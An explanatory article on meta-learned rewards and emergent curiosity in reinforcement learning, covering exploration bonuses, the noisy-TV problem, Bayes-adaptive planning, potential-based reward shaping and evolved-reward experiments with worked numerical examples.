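# Whether curiosity emerges when reward is learned across many tasks or in a changing environment

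## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In that field, curiosity usually means an extra reward that a designer adds so that the program will try unfamiliar things. Animals explore without a designer rewarding them for it, and a common explanation is that exploring helped their ancestors survive and breed. Researchers have been testing a computational version of that explanation since about 2009. They optimise a reward function, or an agent with a memory, only for ordinary task success over many whole lifetimes, and then check whether anything like curiosity has emerged.

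*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that illustrates nearly every term needed to discuss this subject. In a setting like the one it uses, a learner is in a building of empty rooms, where one unmarked floor tile gives a reward of 1. Stepping on the tile ends the attempt, and the next one begins. The tile stays in the same place for the learner's whole life, which may be a couple of hundred attempts. Then an untrained learner takes over, and the tile is in a different place.

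The learner is an agent. At each step it occupies a state (here, its position), takes an action (a move in some direction) and receives a reward, a number that is usually zero. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, generally with a discount factor that makes early reward count more than late reward. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that maps the data an agent has collected to a policy. Since the algorithm is a function, it can also be learned.

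An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end. A lifetime (some papers write "trial") is all the experience of one learner, from its first untrained step until a fresh learner replaces it. The lifetime return is the total task reward over a lifetime, including the episodes the agent spent wandering. The task distribution consists of the tile's possible positions and their probabilities, and each lifetime gets one task from it. The task would be non-stationary if the tile moved partway through a lifetime.

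In its first episode the agent can only search. This is exploration, acting to gain information that may lead to reward later. Once the agent has found the tile, it can walk straight there in every later episode. This is exploitation, acting on what it already knows to be rewarding. The two compete because an episode spent searching is usually not spent collecting reward, and the value of searching depends heavily on how many episodes remain. The right plan for the hidden tile is to search until it turns up, then stop searching for good. This plan depends on there being only one such tile and on the tile staying in place within a lifetime. A new learner cannot know either fact, so it can act on them from the start only if something carries them over from earlier lifetimes.

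### Curiosity rewards that designers write by hand

The reward on the tile is extrinsic because it defines the task. In evolutionary models, the extrinsic reward is the one that directly reflects fitness. An intrinsic reward differs from the task reward and is used in training to help the agent learn. The word "intrinsic" is a little misleading because it suggests a signal from inside the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including the signal for food, which depends on hunger as much as on the food.

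Intrinsic rewards are popular because extrinsic ones are often sparse. An agent that has never touched the tile has received zero for every route it ever took, so it has no grounds for preferring one route to another. The standard remedy is an exploration bonus, and the simplest bonus counts visits:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

Here $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward at step $t$, $N(s_t)$ is the number of times the agent has visited the current state, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 for the first visit to a tile, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. This is curiosity-like in the plainest sense, because it rewards the agent for reaching what is new. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a bonus of this shape trades off exploration and exploitation almost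 optimally in problems small enough to give every state its own counter.

Counting visits fails when the states are camera images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, calculated from a model of how probable each observation is. A state that resembles familiar ones therefore gets a count above zero even on the first visit.

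Another family of bonuses rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and the reward is the size of the model's error. The error is large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the model trains on them, so in a predictable world the bonus fades much as a count bonus does. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use "curiosity" to mean this kind of reward in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

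The best-known failure of rewarding prediction error is the noisy television. If a screen shows random static, no amount of training lets the model predict the next frame. The error stays high, so an agent that maximises error does best by staying in front of the screen. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a version in which the minimum error can be calculated. Half the cells of a 30 × 30 grid show 200 fresh coin flips at every visit. The best guess for each flip is one half, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between the prediction and the observation cannot settle below $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. On the other half of the grid, the error can fall towards zero. As training continues, the reward therefore increasingly favours the random cells, where there is nothing to learn.

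A curiosity bonus can keep an agent watching a television that shows random noise. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this problem to confusing uncertainty that more data would remove with noise that no amount of data can remove. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the bonus as a proxy for the value of information, which is the expected gain in later reward from knowing something before choosing. The bonus is highest in front of the television, even though watching it gives the agent no information that would increase its later reward.

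There are several repairs, none of them complete:

- The agent can earn reward for improvement in its predictions instead of for error. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, stress that such an agent gets nothing for being right, only for getting better. Static offers no lasting improvement, so it stops paying. The drawback is cost, because measuring improvement at every step takes a lot of computation.
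- The model can predict only those features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. Static on a distant screen then drops out. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how a remote control brings the problem back: if one of the agent's own actions changes the channel, the noise is something the agent affects.
- Random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changes what the model has to predict. One neural network gets random weights and keeps them. It turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network trains on the agent's past observations to reproduce those numbers, and its squared error is the bonus. The right answer is a fixed function of what the agent is looking at now, so there is no coin flip to guess.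 A screen that never repeats an image can still hold the agent, though, since every image really is new.

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 intrinsic rewards, each of which amounts to a designer's guess about which experiences will be useful. The guess can be wrong even when there is no television to distract the agent. After the agent has found the hidden tile, the count bonus keeps rewarding it for visiting new corners, because the formula doesn't account for there being only one tile. This bonus shrinks with repeated visits. Caron and colleagues note that a bonus that persists changes the problem the agent is solving and may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

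### Two loops, and the optimal reward problem

The alternative to guessing is to search for the reward function. This takes two nested processes. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime. The outer loop is a slower search over many lifetimes, and it adjusts something that the inner loop takes as given. When the outer loop trains across many tasks so that the agent adapts quickly to a new one, researchers call the whole arrangement meta-reinforcement learning. For the building, with a reward function as the thing to adjust, it runs like this:

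1. Draw a position for the tile from the task distribution, and start an agent with a random policy.
2. Let the agent learn for a full lifetime, with the candidate reward function supplying its reward.
3. Add up the task reward that it actually collected, that is, its lifetime return.
4. Change the reward function so as to raise that return in future lifetimes, and go back to the start.

The agent in the inner loop maximises the candidate reward, whatever behaviour that reward favours, while the outer loop maximises only task reward. The outer loop can therefore arrive at a candidate reward for entering unvisited rooms without anyone specifying it, if agents with that reward find more tiles.

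Meta-reinforcement learning still requires human design. Beck and colleagues observe that it shifts effort from writing the algorithm to building the training tasks and deciding which parts can be learned. The outer loop can also use information that the learner will not have. For instance, in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), the outer loop uses a detailed task reward that gives guidance along the way, while the agents in the final evaluation get only a sparse one.

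Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from the fact that reinforcement learning leaves the source of rewards unspecified, and in 2009 they proposed a general way to fill the gap. The resulting optimal reward problem asks for the reward function that, when a given learner trains on it, yields the highest expected fitness or lifetime return over the task distribution. As a formula, adapted slightly from the 2010 version by Singh and colleagues:

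$$r^{*}_{A} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, T \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

$A$ is the learner and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use. $T$ is a task drawn from the distribution $p$. The history $h$ is everything that happens over one lifetime when $A$ learns task $T$ with reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is the score of that lifetime. Zheng and colleagues take $F$ to be the lifetime return.

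The set $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains the task reward, so the best reward in the set cannot do worse than the task reward. It may do better, because the agent starts out ignorant, learns slowly and has a limited number of steps. Such an agent could collect more food by pursuing something other than food. A learner that could compute the best plan for its entire lifetime, taking all its uncertainty into account, would need no reward beyond the task's own. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner, which is why the formula has the subscript $A$.

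The answer also depends on $\mathcal{R}_A$, the set of reward functions that the outer loop searches. If every function in the set depends only on what the agent sees at this moment, the outer loop cannot find a bonus for unvisited places, however thoroughly it searches, because novelty depends on where the agent has already been. For curiosity to have a chance to emerge, the reward function must have access to the agent's history or some summary of it. If the set consists of a few hand-picked features, whatever emerges will be some combination of those features.

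### Reward function or memory

Learned exploration can also be part of the policy. The standard example is RL², in which the policy is a recurrent neural network whose internal state serves as memory. At each step the network receives the current state, its previous action and the reward that followed. The memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new lifetime begins. The outer loop trains the network's weights on the total task reward of the lifetime. Within a lifetime the weights can stay fixed while the policy adapts entirely through changes in its memory.

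In the building, a trained agent of this sort might sweep the rooms in its early episodes and walk directly to the tile afterwards, though it was only ever rewarded for reaching the tile. Its exploration would be instrumental. The agent would have no curiosity reward, and would explore because the information raised later task reward over the lifetimes of its training.

Zheng and colleagues say that a learned reward function captures "what" the agent should strive for, while a policy with memory captures "how" to behave. Each new learner must still work out how to get the reward, so the knowledge in a reward function takes effect slowly, whereas an agent with a learned policy can act on it from the first step. But a reward for reaching certain places does not depend on which motors move the body there, so in principle a quite different learner could use it.

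In both cases the outer objective shapes the exploration. Beck and colleagues include in it a number $K$, the count of opening episodes whose reward is left out of the score. With $K = 0$ every step counts, so the agent has to explore carefully. A larger $K$ gives it a period in which it can take risks without lowering its score. Two agents with the same tasks and the same memory could learn to explore quite differently if they were trained with different values of $K$.

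### What "curiosity emerged" can mean

Papers in this area report that curiosity, or exploration, emerged. The phrase can stand for any of three claims:

- The agent behaves exploratorily. It goes to places or tries actions that it knows little about, in a way that depends on what it has already seen.
- The agent's reward function pays for novelty or uncertainty. One checks this by looking at the numbers the function gives out, whatever the agent then does.
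- The agent values knowledge for its own sake. It would seek information even where the information could bring it nothing else.

An experiment can establish one of these and leave the others open. A policy with memory can explore thoroughly without any novelty reward, and Rentschler and Roberts (2025) hypothesise in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that a purely greedy objective is enough to produce such behaviour under the right conditions. Conversely, a reward function may include a bonus for uncertainty without producing thorough exploration, because the agent stays in front of a television showing random noise or because the bonus is too small next to the task reward to change behaviour much.

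The claim about knowledge for its own sake is the hardest to define, partly because "for its own sake" has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one comes from Singh and colleagues, who count intrinsic rewards as primary rewards, meaning they are built in from the start of life. Secondary rewards are things that become rewarding during life because they predict a primary reward, as the sound of a tin-opener might for a cat. On this reading, an agent with an inborn novelty bonus does value novelty for its own sake, because it never had to learn that exploring leads to food. This holds even though the outer loop originally installed the bonus because it helped agents get food.

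Many psychologists define curiosity more strictly. *Metacognition of curiosity* defines it as a desire for non-instrumental information, meaning information that brings no direct and immediate benefit such as money or food. It allows that evolution or development may have produced this desire because information is useful in general. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the tasks researchers use to look for the desire in animals. The animal chooses between two options, each of which leads after a short delay to food or to nothing. One option immediately signals which it will be. The animal cannot act on the signal, and in some versions it gives up food to get it. But an animal might prefer the informative option without any interest in information, because a signal that regularly comes before food may become attractive in itself.

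An artificial agent is easier to examine because researchers can read its reward function. Suppose the outer loop produces a reward for entering unvisited rooms that stops once the agent finds the tile. This reward is curiosity-like and primary, but it favors novelty only while novelty can still raise the lifetime return, so it is not evidence of the stronger kind of valuing. To find that, an experimenter would have to offer the agent something new that could not help it and see whether the agent would give up something small to get it.

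## When trying the unknown pays

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a safe option, which gives a reward of 0.1, and an option it has never tried. The untried option's reward is drawn at random at the start of the agent's lifetime. It is +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, and it stays the same for all $N$ episodes. The agent knows these odds and remembers what it finds, so it learns the reward from a single try.

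The first try pays −0.8 on average. The safe option would have paid 0.1, so trying costs 0.9. In nine lifetimes out of ten the agent sees −1 and goes back to the safe option. In the remaining one it sees +1, and earns 0.9 more than the safe option in each of the $N-1$ episodes left. Averaged over all lifetimes the later gain is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (N-1)$, so trying pays if

$$0.09\,(N-1) > 0.9, \quad \text{that is, if } N > 11.$$

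| Episodes in the lifetime | Return if the agent never tries | Expected return if it tries first | Later gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 8.51 | 4.41 |
| 200 | 20.00 | 37.01 | 17.91 |

If the agent tries the unknown at all, it should do so immediately. Waiting doesn't reduce the average immediate loss of 0.9, and it leaves less time to benefit from a discovery. Even at $N = 50$, trying leaves the agent with less reward in 90% of lifetimes (3.9 instead of 5.0), but it collects 50 in the other 10%, which raises the average above 5.0.

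### Changing the terms

The threshold of 11 episodes depends on how often the unknown option is good. If it were good half the time, trying it would lower reward by 0.1 on average at first and raise it by 0.45 in each later episode, so trying it would be worthwhile even in a lifetime of two episodes.

The task can also change within a lifetime. After each episode there is a fixed chance that a new payoff, drawn at the original odds, replaces the old one, and a signal tells the agent when this happens. A discovery is useful only until the next redraw, so the calculation is the same as before, with the length of the stretch between redraws in place of $N$. Because the gain is proportional to the number of episodes after the try, only the average stretch length matters, and it must exceed 11 episodes for a try to be worthwhile (assuming that the lifetime is long enough not to cut many stretches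 short). With a 5% chance of a redraw, the average stretch is 20 episodes, and a try at the start of each one yields a net gain of 0.81 on average. With a 20% chance, the average stretch is 5 episodes, and each try loses 0.54 on average. A changing task therefore gives the agent more occasions to explore but makes each discovery less valuable.

Without the signal, the agent's old knowledge becomes less reliable over time. After a −1, its estimate of the chance that the option is good starts at zero and climbs towards 0.1 without reaching it. A second try is therefore always less promising than the first was, and the agent makes one only after a wait, if at all.

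Discounting has much the same effect as a short life. Suppose the payoff never changes and the lifetime never ends, but a reward $k$ episodes away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The later gain is then $0.09(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 0.09\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 0.9 when $\gamma$ is above 10/11 (about 0.909). The 11 appears again because discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to each episode having a $1-\gamma$ chance of being the last, which makes the expected lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$ episodes, or 11 when $\gamma = 10/11$.

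An agent that counts only the current episode has $\gamma = 0$. It compares −0.8 with 0.1 and never tries, however long it has to live. An agent without memory has no reason to try either, because it could not deliberately return to a good option after finding one. (Rentschler and Roberts tested the same conditions by removing memory, repetition and a long horizon from trained agents.)

### A bonus for agents that cannot plan

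A designer can correct the short-sighted agent by giving it a bonus $b$ for its first try. The agent then compares $-0.8 + b$ with 0.1, and tries if $b$ is above 0.9. But trying is right only in long lifetimes, and a fixed bonus of 1 makes the agent try even when $N = 5$, at an expected loss of 0.54.

The ideal bonus equals the later gain, $0.09(N-1)$, which is the value of information in the example. At $N = 50$ the bonus is 4.41 and the agent tries the unknown option, but at $N = 5$ it is 0.36 and the agent does not. If the agent still has not tried the option when $n$ episodes are left, the bonus is $0.09(n-1)$. It is zero in the last episode because the agent has no later choice to improve.

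The bonus also has to stop after the first try. Suppose that at $N = 50$ the designer instead gave the unknown option a count bonus of $4.41/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th try. An agent that had already seen −1 would keep choosing the option while the bonus exceeded 1.1, which is up to the 16th try. Fifteen of those tries would teach it nothing and would reduce its total reward by 16.5, more than three times what the safe option yields over the whole lifetime. A smaller count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ produces exactly one try, but it also does so at $N = 5$.

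A bonus can correct defects other than short-sightedness. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell point out that many standard algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, act as if their beliefs would never change. In the paper's idealised version of these algorithms, called certainty-equivalent, the agent always follows the plan that looks best on its current beliefs, as though it would keep to that plan whatever it observed.

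Such an agent can count reward from all 50 episodes and still never try the unknown option. On current odds, each try has a lower expected return than the safe option, so the best fixed plan that includes a try is one try followed by 49 safe episodes. That plan has an expected return of 4.1, against 5.0 for never trying. But the agent would change its plan if it tried and saw +1, so the real expected return of trying is 8.51. The difference of 4.41 is again the value of information. In practice these algorithms usually act at random some of the time, so they may find a good option by chance, but they don't try it because of what they would learn.

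### Knowledge as part of the state

To plan correctly, an agent has to account for how its actions change what it knows. The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the agent does not know which of several such processes it is in. It starts with a probability for each, called the prior, and updates these probabilities as it learns. The state of a BAMDP is a pair $\langle s, h \rangle$, where $s$ is the agent's physical situation and $h$ is the history of its observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is a policy in this larger process, and the Bayes-optimal algorithm maximises the expected return, including the reward collected while the agent is still learning.

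In the worked example the physical situation never changes, and the history boils down to three possibilities: untried, known good and known bad. With $n$ episodes left, the two known cases are worth $V_n(\text{good}) = n$ and $V_n(\text{bad}) = 0.1n$. For the untried case,

$$V_n(\text{untried}) = \max\{\,0.1 + V_{n-1}(\text{untried}),\;\; -0.8 + 0.1\,V_{n-1}(\text{good}) + 0.9\,V_{n-1}(\text{bad})\,\}.$$

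At $n = 50$ the two terms are 8.42 and 8.51, so the agent tries the unknown option. The equation contains only task rewards, and trying has the higher value because the agent expects to earn more with what it learns. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing version of this problem, in which the Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, and accepts a slower first race.

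Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 per step. A neighbouring bush is worth 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and each move between the plants reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar values moving to the bush for good at 280, so it stays on the weed. By the same arithmetic, the optimal caterpillar also stays if the discount factor is below about 0.82. Staying is then the best policy for its prior, even though the bush may be much better and the caterpillar will never find out.

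Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impossible as options are added. One untried option gives three states of knowledge, ten give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and twenty give about 3.5 billion, even though one try reveals an option's payoff in this example. When payoffs are noisy, the agent must also track how often it has seen each result.

### Splitting the value in two

Lidayan and colleagues divide the optimal value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an optimal agent with only its initial beliefs, $\bar V^*(\langle s, h_0\rangle)$. The value of information is the rest:

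$$\bar V^*_I(\langle s, h\rangle) = \bar V^*(\langle s, h\rangle) - \bar V^*(\langle s, h_0\rangle).$$

The definition compares against an agent that lacks the information but can still explore later, so it gives a smaller value than the 4.41 in the worked example. At $N = 50$, the value of information from the first try, averaged over the two outcomes, is 0.99, because an agent that skipped this try could make it in the next episode. At $N = 5$, both measures give 0.36, because an agent without the information would not try in the four remaining episodes anyway. Both measures exceed the expected loss of 0.9 from trying exactly when $N$ is above 11, so a bonus based on either one leads to the right decision.

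Separating the value of information from the value of opportunity clarifies what each bonus stands in for. Count bonuses, prediction error and information gain stand in for the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a visible goal stands in for the value of opportunity. The agent learns nothing by approaching the goal, but before training it doesn't know that being near the goal is good. Some researchers have penalised surprise instead, which amounts to assuming in advance that unpredictable places are dangerous. That is sensible for a car among erratic drivers, but in a safe environment such an agent may stay still and look at a wall.

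### Rewards that cannot mislead a planner

A bonus that helps a limited agent can harm one that already plans well. With $N = 5$, a planner correctly avoids the unknown option. A bonus of 1 for the first try raises the planner's score for trying it from −0.04 to 0.96, above the 0.5 for staying safe, so the planner tries it and loses task reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this in ordinary tasks. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 per move and earns 100 at the goal. A designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal and takes nothing off for moves away. One move forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does better to ride back and forth for ever. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment,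 in which the simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. The remedy is to give each state a potential $\Phi$, a number for how desirable it is, and to pay only for differences:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving forward adds the 3 and moving back subtracts it. Over a whole path the intermediate potentials cancel, so every policy's return changes by the same constant and the best policy stays the same.

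Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the whole history, $F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, so that it can also reward what the agent has learned. They prove that if an added reward has this form, the best learning algorithm for the shaped rewards is always Bayes-optimal for the real ones. They also prove that for any added reward without this form, there is some problem where this fails. Other rewards can still be safe in particular tasks. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this point about the original theorem in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, noting that only the potential form is safe whatever the task's dynamics.

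If the agent's lifetime is finite, the potential at the last step has to be zero. In the worked example, the agent would receive its bonus of 1 at the first try and lose it at the end of its life. A planner counts both, and they cancel, so at $N = 5$ it again leaves the option alone. The short-sighted agent counts only the bonus, so it still tries the option when it shouldn't. The theorem guarantees that the bonus won't mislead an agent that finds the optimum, but a poor learner can still go wrong. Bahrpeyma says that such theorems establish safety but not benefit.

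The timing of the subtraction also matters. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes methods that subtract all the accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of each episode. An agent that totals its reward separately for each episode would then gain nothing from the intrinsic reward. Lidayan and colleagues object to such methods because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

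One potential works for both a planner and a short-sighted agent. Klassen remarks that setting the potential equal to the optimal value makes learning easy. In the worked example, this means setting $\phi$ to the $V_n$ of the equation above. At $N = 50$ the shaped reward is then 0 for trying and −0.09 for staying safe. At $N = 5$ it is −0.54 for trying and 0 for staying safe. An agent that considers only the current episode now makes every choice correctly, but writing down this potential requires solving the problem first.

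Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners behave identically, so an inborn reward for reaching a place can produce the same behaviour as an inborn expectation that the place is good.

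### What goes wrong with other bonuses

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on an agent with a recurrent network, trained over many lifetimes. In each lifetime, the agent had ten pulls on two levers, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Without any added reward, the agent switched levers too much early in training and slowly learned to switch less. The researchers therefore encouraged it to explore less by adding a bonus for pulling whichever lever had given a reward first. When they used this bonus as a potential, training sped up and the agent still learned the optimal strategy. The agent never learned that strategy when the bonus was a plain reward, because if the worse lever gave a reward first, the agent could get the most total reward, including the bonus, by continuing to pull it.

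The guarantee is weaker for ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for one good policy in one task. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any margin, every policy that maximises the shaped reward late enough in training is within that margin of the best. This is because such a potential must eventually stop rising noticeably, and it then gives no policy much of an advantage. The number of different levers tried so far is one such potential. With 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, it made a standard learner try more levers and then settle on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour instead kept the learner switching between the right lever and useless ones.

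The outcome was worse for a car that had to back up one side of a valley before it could climb out the other. Rewarded for its distance from the valley floor, the car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the bonus. When the bonus instead used the greatest distance so far as a potential, the car reached the goal sooner than it did without a bonus. Prediction error does not meet the condition, because it rises whenever the agent turns to a noisy television and falls when the agent turns away.

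Caron and colleagues prove that a reward for information gained about the environment fades to zero as the agent becomes certain, whereas count and error bonuses may not fade in time. But the information reward can fade too fast. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, show that information gain shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ tries, while the error in the agent's estimate of an action's value shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 tries, the bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its initial size and the error only to a tenth. An agent that acts greedily on such a bonus can therefore abandon the best action permanently after some bad luck. Using the square root of the information gain fixes this, though for a fixed task the resulting guarantee is no better than the one for visit counts. The worked example avoids the problem only because one try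 reveals everything.

Other bonuses favour the wrong experience even if the agent maximises them perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Or it can play, which keeps the display producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Every policy that maximises a count bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection, and so does every policy that maximises discounted surprise. If the agent is instead rewarded for information about which machine it has, inspecting is the better choice over any finite number of steps. But this reward doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. If no later choice depends on the alarm,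 knowing whether it will ring adds nothing to task reward, so a planner would give up nothing to find out.

### Who needs a curiosity reward

The ideal planner in the worked example does not need a curiosity reward, since its expected return of 8.51 at $N = 50$ is already the highest any agent can reach. A potential-based curiosity reward would not change its choices, and any other kind would either leave them unchanged or make them worse.

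A learner that looks one episode ahead, or that plans as if it would never change its choice, however, gains 3.51 from the right bonus over those 50 episodes. By contrast, the recurrent network with two levers explored too much at first, and a reward for sticking with what had worked helped it. A search over reward functions could in principle produce curiosity or something close to its opposite, and the simulations by Singh and colleagues do find rewards that compensate for the limits of particular learners.

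## Evolved rewards for play and exploration

In 2009, Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward functions for simulated animals looking for food. One of the winning functions favoured opening boxes even while they were empty. In a 2010 experiment, Singh and colleagues found a reward function that gave several times more reward for doing something the agent had not done recently than for eating.

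In these experiments, an agent's fitness is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime. This number stands in for reproductive success, and the researchers note that they could just as well have counted births. The fitness-based reward translates fitness into reward as directly as possible, by giving the agent a higher reward on steps when it has just eaten than on any other step.

The best reward can never have lower average fitness than the fitness-based reward, because the search includes the fitness-based reward. It may still do worse in some individual worlds. A real search also estimates each average from a limited number of simulated lives, so it can overrate a lucky candidate. The guarantee doesn't establish whether any reward does strictly better, or what behavior such a reward would encourage.

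In the simplest experiment, which involves no play, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. With much larger penalties, agents drank so much that they ate too rarely. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) still uses the task as a test-bed because practitioners have struggled to write good rewards for it by hand.

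### Opening empty boxes

The boxes experiment uses the same grid, which barriers divide into four rooms with gaps between them. Two boxes occupy two of the four corners, in one of six equally likely arrangements, and stay there for the agent's whole life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step and, once closed, it contains food again.

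The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for each action in each state. After each step it adjusts the value of the action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. The table starts with random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001.

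Each candidate reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. It ignored the agent's location. The researchers evaluated 54,000 such functions, tried several learning rates and amounts of random action for each, and averaged fitness over 200 sampled worlds. (This brute-force search is slow, and Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced it with gradual adjustment of the reward during the agent's life.)

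There were two conditions. In the constant condition, a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half. No agent can score before step 10,000 in the step condition, so what it does until then can raise fitness only through what it learns. The search found these rewards:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
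|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
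| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Even the best fitness-based rewards make the agent explore. In the step condition, such a reward gives the agent −0.01 for every hungry step, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ permanent hunger is worth −0.01 × 100 = −1. The table of values starts near zero, which is far too high. Any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the actions it has not tried, so it tries those next. A fitness-based reward that gives exactly zero for hunger cannot have this effect, and the best reward beat it by a large margin.

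In the step condition, the fitness-based agent learns nothing useful about the boxes in the first half of its life, because it receives a reward of −0.01 at every step, whether it is opening a box or walking into a wall. The best reward function gives −0.01 for a hungry step with a half-open box and −0.05 for any other hungry step, so an agent using it learns where the boxes are and how to open them. Once food appears at step 10,000, this agent's fitness rises at a nearly constant rate. The fitness-based agent's fitness rises slowly at first, because it still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

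Opening a box earns a positive reward only in the constant condition, where it leads to a meal a step later. In the step condition, the best reward function gives −0.01 for opening a box, the same as the fitness-based reward gives for being hungry. It favours boxes only by giving every other hungry state a lower reward. Singh and colleagues describe the outcome as positive reward for activities that do not directly raise fitness, and write that this was especially evident in the step condition. That description fits the behaviour, but not the reward values in the step condition.

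Adding 0.05 to every entry would turn this into a reward of 0.04 for opening a box and zero for the other hungry states. An agent with unlimited time to learn would behave the same under both versions, but this agent probably would not, because the shift would remove the optimism that makes it try new actions. The search therefore seems to have combined a general push to try actions with a mild preference for opening boxes.

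Agents with the best reward also run back and forth between the two boxes and eat from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stay near one box and wait for it to close. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, and the walk between boxes takes fewer, averaged over the six arrangements. The researchers chose the closing probability by experiment so that running between the boxes would be better than waiting at one. Agents with some other candidate rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

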